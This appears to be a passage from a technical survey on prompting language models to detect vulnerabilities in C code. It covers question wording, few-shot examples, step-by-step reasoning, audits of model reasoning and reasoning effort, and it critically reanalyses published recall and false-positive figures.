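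Much smaller changes in wording than naming a bug can also matter. In *Beyond prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025) tested ten versions of the open question and ten inverted versions, which asked whether the code was free of vulnerabilities, on 154 Java methods, half of them vulnerable. Their main models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 7B, were already old, but the design was thorough. They asked each question ten times, collected 123,200 free-text replies, and spent 350 hours sorting them by hand into "vulnerable", "not vulnerable" and no answer.

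The table shows GPT-3.5's results for six wordings of the question. A "vulnerable" verdict counts as a "yes", even where the question was inverted. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published counts and exclude replies without a verdict.

| Wording | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code? | 99% | 90% | 0.52 |
| Does the code below contain vulnerabilities? | 63% | 56% | 0.53 |
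| Check the code below for any vulnerabilities | 85% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Are vulnerabilities absent in the following code? | 85% | 83% | 0.52 |
| Does the code below have no vulnerabilities? | 89% | 81% | 0.52 |
| Check the code below if no vulnerabilities are present | 60% | 48% | 0.56 |

Recall differed by 36 points between "do vulnerabilities exist" and "does the code contain vulnerabilities", although the two questions mean the same thing. The false-positive rate again moved with recall, and precision barely changed. The last wording has the highest precision of the 20, but with 77 methods of each kind, such a small lead could easily be due to chance.

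GPT-3.5 leaned towards reporting vulnerabilities rather than towards answering "yes". When asked whether vulnerabilities were absent, it still reported most methods as vulnerable, whereas a preference for "yes" would have led it to clear most of them. Inverting the question did change many individual verdicts, however. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the wordings "contain vulnerabilities" and "have no vulnerabilities" produced opposite verdicts on 42 of the 154 methods.

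A similar effect appeared when GPT-3.5 first evaluated the code and then gave its final verdict in answer to a separate question. The question "Is the code vulnerable?" produced a recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 67%. Both rose to 96% when the question was "Can you find a vulnerability?"

Hinrichs and colleagues found that F1 varied by up to ten points between equivalent questions, and concluded that wording has a large effect on performance. But F1 can rise just because a model answers "yes" more often. The "exist" wording had an F1 of 0.68 and the "contain" wording 0.58, although their precision was almost equal. A short follow-up with two newer code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, used only the best-scoring wordings and again found precision between 0.49 and 0.55.

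### Adding instructions and taking them out

Prompts tend to grow as people respond to each mistake by adding an instruction. GitHub Security Lab, which uses models to look for flaws in open-source software, has become wary of this. Its researcher Peter Stöckli told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that older models needed more prompting for the same task, but that one can "overprompt" current models and restrict them too much. The team compares prompts for each model and discards added instructions that bring no benefit.

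Stöckli gave no measurements. The team's audits use agents that work through whole projects, and the first audits looked for login and access-control flaws. Asking a single yes-or-no question about a C function is a much narrower task. It still makes sense to remove prompt text that doesn't help, provided that the prompts are compared on safe code as well as buggy code.

For the `fan_speed` question, that means running each candidate wording on the same set of vulnerable/patched pairs and comparing recall minus the false-positive rate. This takes a fair number of pairs. If a model gets 20% of pairs right and reverses 5%, the true difference is 15 points, but a measurement on 50 pairs will typically be off by six or seven points. Two wordings would have to differ by much more than that for the comparison to be informative, and the best wording for one model may not be the best for another.

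## Adding solved examples to the prompt

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt don't change the model's parameters. They are just more text for it to read, and because its training consisted largely of continuing text, it tends to continue whatever pattern they set. A model can pick up several things from that pattern:

- **The form of the answer.** After two functions that each end in a bare "Yes" or "No", a third bare word is the likely continuation. *To Err is Machine* (2024), an early study of prompts for this task, notes that examples condition a model to reply in the same format.
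- **The share of "yes" answers.** If most of the examples contain a bug, the model may answer "yes" more often, whatever the code.
- **What the bug looks like.** An example can show that ignoring a return value leaves a variable unset.

Solved examples can teach the model the answer format, which helps if its replies were previously unreadable. They can also teach it the share of "yes" answers, but that only moves its threshold for answering "yes". To get better at telling buggy functions from safe ones, the model has to learn something about the bug.

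### A pair of examples for `fan_speed`

This prompt asks about the original `fan_speed` and uses one vulnerable/patched pair as its examples.

```text
You are reviewing C code for memory-safety bugs. For each function,
say whether it contains a use of an uninitialised variable (CWE-457).
Count it as one if, for some value of the argument, the function uses
a variable before the program has stored a value in it.
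```

/* Returns 0 if it stored a level in *out, -1 if it stored nothing. */
int get_level(int tank, int *out);

Function 1:
int pump_on(int tank)
{
    int level;

    get_level(tank, &level);
    return level < 20;
}
Answer: Yes

Function 2:
int pump_on(int tank)
{
    int level;

    if (get_level(tank, &level) != 0)
        return 0;
    return level < 20;
}
Answer: No

/* Returns 0 if it stored a reading in *value, -1 if it stored nothing. */
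int read_sensor(int channel, int *value);

Function 3:
int fan_speed(int channel)
{
    int temp;

    read_sensor(channel, &temp);
    if (temp > 70)
        return 100;
    return 40;
}
Answer:
```

The examples use a different function because a solved `fan_speed` would give the answer away. One is labeled "yes" and the other "no", and their code differs only in the check, so the model can't attribute the labels to length or vocabulary. *To Err is Machine* used similar pairs, with the code from before and after a fix in one prompt.

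A model might still infer from the pair that an unchecked call means "yes" and a checked call means "no". That rule gives the wrong answer for helper B, where the unchecked call is safe, and for helper C, where the checked call isn't. Two more examples would counter it. One is an unchecked call to a helper that always stores a value, labelled "No", and the other is a checked call to a helper that can return 0 without storing anything, labelled "Yes". The labels would still be balanced, and the presence of a check would no longer predict the answer.

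### When the labels move the verdict

Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, compared several ways of choosing examples. One runs the model over a training set and picks functions that the model misjudged, on the theory that these expose its weaknesses. Another picks the training functions most similar to the one being checked. To measure similarity, a separate model turns each function into a list of numbers, and the lists are compared. The baselines were a prompt with no examples and a prompt with 20 random ones.

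The table shows results for two of the paper's three models on 200 functions from PrimeVul. Because half of the functions are vulnerable, the false-positive rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, recall | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, false-positive rate | GPT-5-mini, recall | GPT-5-mini, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 75% | 68% |
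| 20 random | 23% | 23% | 60% | 48% |
| 20 past mistakes | 100% | 100% | 49% | 39% |
| 20 most similar | 6% | 9% | 62% | 51% |
| 10 mistakes and 10 similar | 34% | 39% | 60% | 45% |

Qwen went from clearing almost everything to flagging everything, and its accuracy was 50% both times. But its F1 rose from almost zero to 0.67, which is the score for always answering "yes" on a balanced set. Hannan and colleagues point out this problem with F1, but they also rely on F1 when they say that mixtures of mistakes and similar functions are more resilient. Their best F1 for the small model Gemma 3 4B on SVEN's C and C++ functions was 0.67. With the mixture that produced this score, the model flagged 95% of the vulnerable functions and 88% of the safe ones.

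GPT-5-mini, by contrast, flagged fewer functions when given examples. Its false-positive rate fell somewhat more than its recall, so the gap between them widened from 7 points to between 10 and 15. The test used only 100 functions of each kind and a single run, so chance could explain this. Randomly chosen examples also widened the gap on SVEN's C and C++ functions, from 7 points to 20, but narrowed it on DiverseVul, from 19 to 12.

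The clearest sign that labels were driving the verdicts comes from a variation on the first method. Hannan and colleagues ran Gemma over the SVEN training functions five times with 20 random examples in the prompt. They then built new example sets from the functions Gemma had judged wrongly every time or correctly every time.

| Source of the examples | Gemma's recall | Gemma's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
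| Functions it always misjudged | 0% | 50% |
| Functions it always judged correctly | 96% | 50% |

The share of "yes" labels among the examples probably explains the reversal. With random examples, Gemma flagged 78% of the vulnerable test functions and 77% of the safe ones. If it also flagged most of the training functions, its mistakes were mostly safe functions, labelled "no", and its successes were mostly vulnerable ones, labelled "yes". Gemma seems to have repeated whichever label was more common in the prompt.

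The order of the examples could have a similar effect. A model that tends to repeat the last label it read would answer "no" more often after the `pump_on` pair above, and "yes" more often if the two examples were swapped. Hannan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the arrangement of examples affects performance, but they did not vary it in their comparison. Running the prompt in both orders is an easy way to check for this effect.

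### Similar functions, or one simple pair

Choosing similar functions as examples worked much better on Python. GPT-5-mini found 84% of the vulnerable Python functions in SVEN with or without examples, but similar examples cut its false alarms from 12 of 38 safe functions to 2, so it got better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. Similar examples also raised Qwen's accuracy on DiverseVul's C and C++ functions from 50% to 66%.

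Qwen may have shown no such gain on PrimeVul and SVEN's C functions because both test sets, like their training sets, consist of vulnerable/patched pairs. The two versions of a function have nearly the same nearest neighbours, and those neighbours often come in pairs with opposite labels, so they offer little help in choosing between the versions. DiverseVul's functions are unpaired, so a model could gain there by copying the labels of similar functions. Pairing can't be the whole explanation, though, because SVEN's Python functions are also paired and Qwen did gain on them. Those functions cover only four types of flaw, and their fixes may be easier to recognise.

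*Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that similar examples beat random ones at every number of examples tested, with the clearest advantage at about three to five. The task was to name the categories of flaw in a piece of code, not to give a yes-or-no verdict. In the same study, simply assigning the labels of the one or two most similar functions also did well, so some of the benefit of similar examples may come from their labels.

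Hannan's later thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token in the prompt contributed to Qwen's answer when the prompt included similar examples. Of the 50 most influential tokens, 40 to 52% were in the examples, and fewer than 2% were in the code that the fix changed, even when the verdict was right. The changed tokens ranked, on average, between 584th and 1,604th, depending on the test set.

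These figures suggest that a model can reach a correct verdict without relying on the faulty line. But examples take up much of such a prompt and a fix often changes only a few tokens, so some imbalance would occur even if every token mattered equally. The method is also an imperfect guide to what a model computes. The test covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but not C.

*Optimization of Few-Shot Prompting Examples for Vulnerability Detection in Code* (2026), a study from Heriot-Watt University, found that a single pair of minimal, hand-written examples worked significantly better than larger numbers of more complex ones for detecting memory-management flaws. The study searched for good prompts using grammatical evolution, which builds variants from a set of rules, keeps the best and recombines them. This kind of search can favour prompts that happen to suit the functions used to score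 them, so the winning prompt needs to be tested on new code. The result still makes sense for a bug such as an uninitialised read, because the missing check is the only difference between the examples in a ten-line pair, whereas a real 200-line function has many irrelevant details that the model could imitate.

### The same four examples, opposite effects

Using equal numbers of vulnerable and patched examples does not guarantee a stable result. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) tested four open models on 263 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The pairs came from 200 flaws in Linux and Chromium, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the models' release. The few-shot prompt contained one pair from each project, and every model received the same four functions. Lu and Lagaisse removed both example pairs from the test, so the prompt never included the other version of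 a function being tested.

The counts below follow from the published percentages. A flaw counts as detected if the model flagged at least one of its vulnerable functions.

| Model | Flaws detected, no examples | Flaws detected, four examples | Pairs right, no examples | Pairs right, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 40 | 92 | 11 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite | 68 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
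| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 18 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The examples helped Mistral and hurt the other three on both measures. Mistral detected 52 more flaws but got only four more pairs right, so most of its new "yes" verdicts did not come with a correct "no" on the patched version. DeepSeek answered "yes" much less often. Both models received the same two "yes" and two "no" labels, so the balance of labels can't explain why their answers shifted in opposite directions.

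The models also classified all 13,326 functions in the affected files, only about 2% of which were vulnerable. Mistral's F1 rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, while always answering "yes" would have scored about 3.9%. A third prompt, which listed security considerations to work through, gave no more consistent results across the models. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model may make better use of the same examples.

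### Two examples for GPT-5.4

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Müller-Uri and Pykälistö, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, tested newer models on PrimeVul. It covered only buffer overflows, null dereferences and closely related flaws, not uninitialised reads. The few-shot prompt included one vulnerable and one safe function, picked at random from short functions to keep costs down. A limit of 30 tokens per reply left the models almost no room for reasoning.

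Under 1% of the test functions were vulnerable, so accuracy was almost the same as the share of safe functions correctly labeled safe. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was therefore about 100% minus its accuracy.

| GPT-5.4's prompt | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67% | 74% | 33% | 41 points |
| Two examples | 77% | 65% | 23% | 42 points |

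With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" less often but was no better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. Müller-Uri and Pykälistö conclude that the examples made it worse, because its reported F1 fell from 7.1% to 4.6%. But the 7.1% was calculated from a precision of 3.7%, which is inconsistent with their other results. The reported accuracy and recall, combined with the base rate implied by the other rows of their table, give a precision of about 1.9% and an F1 of about 3.7%, so the examples would have raised F1 slightly.

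The thesis reports the same scores for Claude Opus 4.7 with and without examples, to three decimal places on all four measures. Over thousands of functions, this is more likely a reporting error than a coincidence, so it is poor evidence that examples made no difference.

For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, two examples raised accuracy from 21% to 91%, while recall fell from 34% to 2%. Some of the accuracy gain came from fewer unreadable replies, which the thesis counted as wrong. The rest probably came from the model answering "no" more often, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 99% accuracy.

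### YES or NO in 2024

An earlier test used examples of uninitialised reads. In *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024) had four open models write short C programs, then asked each model whether the programs contained each of four types of flaw. They took the correct answers from Infer, a static analyser made by Meta, and checked its reports by hand. Each model answered 1,424 YES-or-NO questions about 356 programs, and the correct answer was YES for only 25 of them.

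The example of a flawed program computes a number in a sequence. It sets the variable `temp` inside a loop that starts at 3, so if the argument is 0 or less, the loop never runs and the program returns an unset `temp`. The counterexample, a program that converts a number to binary, gives every variable a value when declaring it. A model could therefore tell the two apart by noticing a variable declared without a value, though such declarations are often harmless. The same two examples also appeared in prompts about other flaws, such as memory leaks.

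Dolcetti and colleagues compared a plain prompt with three that added the two examples, a request to work step by step, or both. Each table cell shows the number of flaws found out of 25 and then the false-positive rate, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Plain | Examples | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 25 / 81% | 22 / 74% | 25 / 85% | 23 / 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 / 4% | 1 / 2% | 4 / 7% | 1 / 0.3% |
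| Llama 3 70B | 6 / 9% | 3 / 4% | 3 / 3% | 5 / 2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 / 4% | 3 / 5% | 0 / 1% | 14 / 16% |

Examples alone did not help any model find more flaws. For three of the four models, recall and the false-positive rate both fell. Mixtral gained the most with both additions, as its recall rose by 44 points and its false-positive rate by about 12. However, the answer format put YES or NO before the explanation, so the written reasoning could not have informed the verdict. The table is mainly of historical interest because it covers only 25 flaws and the models are old.

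### Checking whether examples help

These studies give little reason to add random examples to every prompt. Examples are more likely to help when a model doesn't follow the written format, or when it keeps missing one specific pattern, as GPT-4 did with return-value checks in LLift. A current model may not need examples even in those cases. An example may also add nothing if a sentence such as the comment on `read_sensor` already states the rule.

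An auditor can measure the effect of solved examples by running each version of the prompt on the same vulnerable/patched pairs, leaving out any pair that contains a function used as an example. Everything else has to stay the same, including comments about helper functions. Here are invented results for 200 pairs.

| Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
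| One pair, "yes" example last | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| One pair, "no" example last | 55% | 44% | 11 points |
| Four examples, with the check no longer a clue | 67% | 47% | 20 points |

Swapping the order of the two examples changes recall by 25 points, but with either order the model distinguishes the versions no better than it does with no examples. With four examples, the model finds more bugs and raises fewer false alarms, so this looks like a real improvement.

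Comparing the prompts pair by pair shows whether luck could explain the gain. Score each pair +1 if right, −1 if reversed and 0 otherwise, so that the average is again recall minus the false-positive rate. Suppose that switching from no examples to four changes the score of 50 pairs, each by one point, with 35 going up and 15 going down:

- Gain: (35 − 15) / 200 = 10 points.
- Typical variation if the examples made no difference: √50 / 200 ≈ 3.5 points.

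A gain nearly three times the typical variation is unlikely to be luck, unless the auditor tried many sets of examples and kept the best. In that case, that set needs a second test on new pairs.

It also helps to run a version whose examples are unrelated to uninitialised reads, such as two functions that add numbers, one of them with an out-of-bounds read. The question above those examples would have to be about out-of-bounds reads, but the answer format and the balance of labels would match the real prompt. If the model does just as well with this version on `fan_speed` and similar functions, the original examples taught it the format or shifted its threshold, but did not make it better at recognising uninitialised reads.

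## Asking for reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. With a one-word answer format, the model has to work out everything about `fan_speed` before it writes "Yes" or "No". If it writes a chain-of-thought first, it can note that `read_sensor` may return without storing anything, and that note is then part of the text its verdict depends on. This seems well suited to finding an uninitialised read, because the model can check line by line whether one variable is set.

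To ask for such a trace, replace the last line of the sample prompt with this:

```text
Trace the variable temp through the function, line by line. After
each line, state whether temp is set on every path, and name any
path on which it is not. Then answer on a new line: Yes or No.
```

The verdict has to come last, or the trace can't influence it.

Here are two traces that a model might write about the original `fan_speed`, given a prompt that includes helper A's code.

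| Line | Sound trace | Faulty trace |
|---|---|---|
| `int temp;` | `temp` is unset. | `temp` is unset. |
| `read_sensor(channel, &temp);` | For a channel outside 0 to 7, the helper returns −1 and stores nothing, so `temp` may still be unset. | The helper copies `readings[channel]` for any channel, so channel 9 puts a value from beyond the array into `temp`. |
| `if (temp > 70)` | Channel 9 reaches this line with `temp` unset. | Channel 9 reaches this line with a meaningless value in `temp`. |
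| Verdict | Yes | Yes |

The faulty trace omits the helper's range check, but its verdict is still correct for the original code. In the patched version, a failed call leads straight to `return 100`, so the sound trace changes and its verdict becomes "no". The faulty trace does not include the return value, so it stays the same and produces a false positive.

### Where the reasoning broke in 2024

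*To Err is Machine* tested 14 models on SVEN's 386 vulnerable/patched pairs. Two of its prompts included worked reasoning, one taken from published descriptions of flaws and the other from a static analyser's proofs. No combination of model and prompt beat guessing by more than about five points.

To find out why, the researchers read 300 replies that called a function vulnerable. They found no mistake in 44% of them. The table shows some of the mistakes in the rest, and one reply could contain several. Where two numbers appear, the second is the number of replies that discussed that kind of code.

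| Part of the reasoning | Mistake | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the code | Misread a check for null or for array bounds | 80 of 159 |
| Understanding the code | Misread a string operation | 3 of 29 |
| Understanding the code | Misread arithmetic | 8 of 96 |
| Understanding the code | Misread a pointer operation | 9 of 147 |
| Understanding the code | Misread an allocation or a call to `free` | 4 of 81 |
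| Drawing conclusions | Conclusion does not follow | 14 |
| Drawing conclusions | Reply contradicts itself | 14 |
| Anywhere | Invented detail | 15 |

The models usually understood individual operations but misread half of the checks. This is partly because the sample consisted of "yes" verdicts, and overlooking a check can easily lead to a wrong "yes". In a sample of "no" verdicts, the models might more often have described protections that weren't in the code. When the researchers marked the checks in the prompt, some models misread fewer of them, but other reasoning errors could still make the verdict wrong.

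Hand checking can also be wrong. In one example, a function rejects two counts if either is above 32,766, then adds one to each and multiplies them together and by the size of a pointer. GPT-4 flagged the product as possibly exceeding 32 bits. The researchers scored this as a mistake because they calculated that the largest product fits with eight-byte pointers. But 32,767 × 32,767 × 8 is about 8.6 billion, and the largest unsigned 32-bit number is about 4.3 billion. GPT-4's answer was therefore correct if the program keeps the size in 32 bits, although the product would just fit with four-byte pointers.

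### Steps written for one kind of bug

A more specific prompt can list what to check for a particular type of bug. Ceka, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, had GPT-4 write such instructions for four types. Some prompts also included a synthetic pair of vulnerable and patched code, with reasoning that applied the instructions to each version. They tested each type on 23 pairs from SVEN and averaged three runs. The table compares the best prompt for each type with a plain question and an instruction to give no extra information.

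| Bug | Best prompt | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, best | Pairs right, plain | Pairs right, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereference | Instructions and worked reasoning | 54% | 58% | 10% | 25% |
| Use-after-free | Instructions only | 51% | 59% | 9% | 25% |
| Integer overflow | Instructions and worked reasoning | 46% | 60% | 6% | 33% |
| Command injection | Instructions only | 59% | 77% | 20% | 54% |

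Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right and reverse another 25%. For the two memory-safety bugs, right pairs outnumbered reversed ones by 16 to 19 points with the best prompt, compared with 3 to 7 with the plain one. The true gain is probably smaller, because Ceka and colleagues chose the best of several prompts and models on the same functions they used to report its score. With 23 pairs, each pair also counts for more than four points. Two of the four winning prompts had no worked reasoning, so much of the benefit may have come from the instructions. LLift's staged prompts were also specific to one kind of bug, but they let the model request missing code.

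Ceka's team also read 276 replies and found only three that gave a correct verdict for a wrong reason. That low count may mean little. For null dereference, GPT-3.5 judged 23 of 46 functions correctly, and the reviewers found its reasoning sound in all 23 cases. But it had called most of the vulnerable functions safe, and calling all 46 safe would also have produced 23 correct verdicts.

### A record that a program can check

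Free-form reasoning is hard to audit because an unsupported claim can go unnoticed among correct ones. Hu and colleagues had two security experts read the reasoning behind the 64-pair verdict scores. Depending on the model, 19 to 34% of replies relied on claims that could not be confirmed from the supplied code. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, cleared the kernel function `disk_seqf_stop`, claiming that callers always pass it a valid pointer by accepted kernel convention.

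According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the published table doesn't contain that figure. The closest number in the table is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's claims about outside knowledge, such as known flaws, that were wrong. Only 44% of Sonnet 5's replies contained any claims about outside knowledge.

To make the reasoning easier to check, Hu's team built an auditing system called VERA. It asks the model for a structured record of the relevant pointers, the operations on them and each change of state. The published rules cover memory that a program allocates and frees, but the same idea works for initialisation. A record for the original `fan_speed` could look like this:

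```text
1. Scope       temp starts UNSET
               operations: read_sensor(channel, &temp); temp > 70
2. Trace       path A: read_sensor returns -1
                   after the call     temp UNSET
                   at temp > 70       temp UNSET
               path B: read_sensor returns 0
                   after the call     temp SET
                   at temp > 70       temp SET
3. Properties  CWE-457 violated on path A
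4. Verdict     vulnerable
```

VERA then looks for eight kinds of failure. The examples in the table are adapted to `fan_speed`.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope error | The record gives `temp` a starting value of 0. |
| External assumption | Without the helper's code, the model takes it as fact that `read_sensor` always stores a reading. |
| Wrong state change | The record marks `temp` as set after the helper returned −1. |
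| Alias error | The model doesn't recognise that `*value` in the helper and `temp` in the caller are the same memory. |
| Incomplete trace | The trace goes from the declaration to the comparison and skips the call. |
| Fabricated path | In the patched version, the trace reaches the comparison after a failed call. |
| Reliance on dead code | The model counts a store inside `if (0)`. |
| Inconsistent verdict | The record shows a violation on path A but ends with "safe". |

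Ordinary code does most of the checking by comparing the record with the parsed source and looking for contradictions within the record. Other language models check assumptions and aliases, and help check that the verdict is consistent. When Hu and colleagues inserted errors, the code found every invalid path and every wrong state change. But GPT-4.1, which checked the assumptions, caught only 20 to 47% of the inserted assumptions, depending on the type of bug. This is a serious gap for uninitialised reads, where an assumption about a helper function can decide the verdict.

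### The same mistakes behind right and wrong verdicts

The main audit covered six models and 851 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable and a safe version of a function. The pairs covered five types of memory and resource bug, none of them uninitialised reads. The table gives the share of records that failed each check, leaving out a check for dead code that found almost nothing. The last column shows how often both versions would fail if their errors were independent, calculated from the separate rates for vulnerable and safe functions.

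| Check | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Both versions fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% | 44% | 25% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Complete trace | 31% | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Consistent verdict | 64% | 59% | 50% | 38% |

Flaws in the reasoning were about as common when the verdict was right as when it was wrong, so an auditor can't take a correct verdict as a sign of sound reasoning. The result also weakens Hu and colleagues' suggestion that analysts could use VERA to filter out bad reports, because a filter that removes right and wrong verdicts at the same rate doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. VERA can still show a reviewer which claim to check first.

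Many of the flaws may not have affected the verdict. The scope check, for example, requires the record to list every relevant pointer and operation, so a record can fail for omitting a harmless one. The rigid format may also cause some errors that free-form reasoning would avoid.

The patched versions show that many errors come from features that both versions share. A model that misreads a loop in the original will probably misread it again after the fix, since the fix usually changes only a few lines elsewhere. If the misreading leads to a "yes", the model answers "yes" for both versions, as with the faulty trace of `fan_speed`. But a repeated error may not have caused the verdict, since a careful reader could make the same harmless slip in both versions and still notice the new check.

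In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether the cause a model gave for the bug matched the real one. Across ten models, about 30% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, correctly flagged a function in which `strncpy` reads out of bounds, but it attributed the bug to a nearby `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed the explanation would have left the bug in place. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the causes and did not require every intermediate step to be correct, which is a more lenient standard than VERA's.

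### Models that reason by default

Before 2025, the usual way to get a model to write out its reasoning was to ask for it in the prompt. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that about 20% of replies to a chain-of-thought prompt gave an ambiguous answer, compared with 9% when the prompt added a structured verification step.

Many current models reason before answering without being asked, and some let the user set the level of reasoning effort. Adding "Let's think step by step" probably helps these models little, since their training already encourages step-by-step reasoning. The 2026 tests below varied the effort setting but not the instructions, so they don't measure the phrase's effect.

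*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on C and C++. An agent (a model that can use tools) reads a function and the surrounding project and lists suspicious statements. A second agent then confirms each one, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The function gets a "yes" if the second agent confirms at least one statement. The table shows the results on 200 PrimeVul pairs, with rates calculated from the published pair counts. A pair counts as right for the right reason if the second agent also confirmed a truly exploitable statement and another model accepted its explanation.

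| Model and effort | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference | Pairs right | Right for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, medium | 42% | 23% | 19 points | 47 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 84% | 61% | 23 | 59 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 59% | 37% | 22 | 52 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 89% | 52% | 37 | 78 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 94% | 54% | 40 | 84 | 73 |

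Opus 5.5 gave a sound reason for 73 of the 84 pairs it got right, a much better result than the earlier audits suggest. But it still flagged more than half of the patched functions.

Extra effort raised the difference between recall and the false-positive rate by only three points for Opus 5.5, which could be chance, since each setting was run only once. The explanations improved more clearly. The number of vulnerable functions in which Opus confirmed a truly exploitable statement for an acceptable reason rose from 131 to 146. The additional reasoning therefore helped Opus more with explaining real bugs than with recognising fixes. The run with extra effort took 3.7 times as long and cost 3.5 times as much.

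Other models responded differently to reasoning. On 49 pairs, extra-high effort raised the number of bugs that Sonnet 5.5 located and explained from 22 to 36, but Opus 5.5 matched that at medium effort for a third of the cost. Qwen 3.8 located and explained 52 bugs with reasoning and 51 without, though reasoning made its confirmed statements more precise. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 listed an exploitable statement in 59% of vulnerable functions without reasoning, 73% at high effort and 78% at maximum effort, but maximum effort also added more false leads.

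Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that having a model reason helps more reliably than having it reason more. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) found that reasoning models outperformed similar models without reasoning in a system that retrieves knowledge about past flaws, although the best still got only 29% of pairs right. In *RustMizan* (2026), which tested Rust code rather than C, moving Claude Opus 5 from low to high effort changed its score for locating faulty lines by −0.2 points, with an uncertainty range of −6.0 to +5.1.

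### Training a model to reason about vulnerabilities

A model can also learn this kind of reasoning in training. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They asked each larger model about every training sample eight times, discarded replies with the wrong final answer and kept the shortest correct one. When no reply was correct, they added hand-written guidance on that type of flaw and asked again, which produced about 30% more usable samples. They then trained the small model on these replies and on shorter summaries of them.

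The resulting model outperformed both of its teacher models, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a mixture of real and synthetic functions. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Nie and colleagues also trained the same base model to give only answers. The answer-only model did worse, especially on types of flaw that were missing from the training data. This is good evidence that learning to reason helped, though the comparison models are now old.

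However, the training method selected reasoning by its final answer, and Lu's team found that many correct answers rest on wrong reasoning. The training data therefore probably includes some flawed reasoning.

More reasoning at test time helped little here too. The model's replies averaged only 362 tokens, and taking the majority verdict of 4, 8 or 16 replies gave little or no consistent improvement over a single reply.

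Training can also create a response bias. After Nie's team trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, it missed many more bugs. The highest reward for a "yes" required the right type of flaw as well as the right verdict, so "safe" was easier to get right. The researchers suspect that the model learned to favor "safe" for this reason, but they did not test the explanation separately.

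### Too many alarms or too few

The studies disagree about whether models more often flag safe code or miss vulnerable code. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models in the VERA audit judged, 103 were safe functions that every model flagged as vulnerable, and 37 were vulnerable functions that every model missed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, instead conclude that models "systematically err toward declaring code safe". They argue that models treat a plausible reason for safety as sufficient when proof is needed.

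The LeanGuard system uses the model mainly to correct a list of facts about the code. Lean, a proof checker, then looks for a protection that covers each dangerous operation, and a final step weighs Lean's result against the model's own verdict. The table compares LeanGuard with the model it uses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when that model judges functions directly. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores.

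| Bug named in advance | Recall, direct | False-positive rate, direct | Recall, LeanGuard | False-positive rate, LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 26% | 12% | 39% | 14% |
| Double free | 30% | 9% | 55% | 20% |
| Buffer overflow | 60% | 31% | 71% | 39% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 74% | 48% | 78% | 51% |
| Null dereference | 72% | 61% | 89% | 79% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro does lean strongly towards "safe" for use-after-free and double free, but for null dereference it leans the other way and flags most of the safe functions. Zhao and colleagues' general conclusion therefore goes beyond their results. LeanGuard improves F1 for every bug type in the table. For use-after-free and double free, it widens the gap between the rates by 11 to 14 points. For null dereference, both rates rise by about the same amount, so it mainly lowers the threshold for flagging a function.

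The pattern may come partly from how each bug looks in code. Many functions follow a pointer without checking it first, so a model can easily find something to call a null dereference. A use-after-free depends on the order of events, and another function may do the freeing. In one kernel example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified that `release_sock` only releases a lock, but it missed an earlier call that could have made the object invalid. It made the same mistake in all three runs, and so did two coding agents running on the same model.

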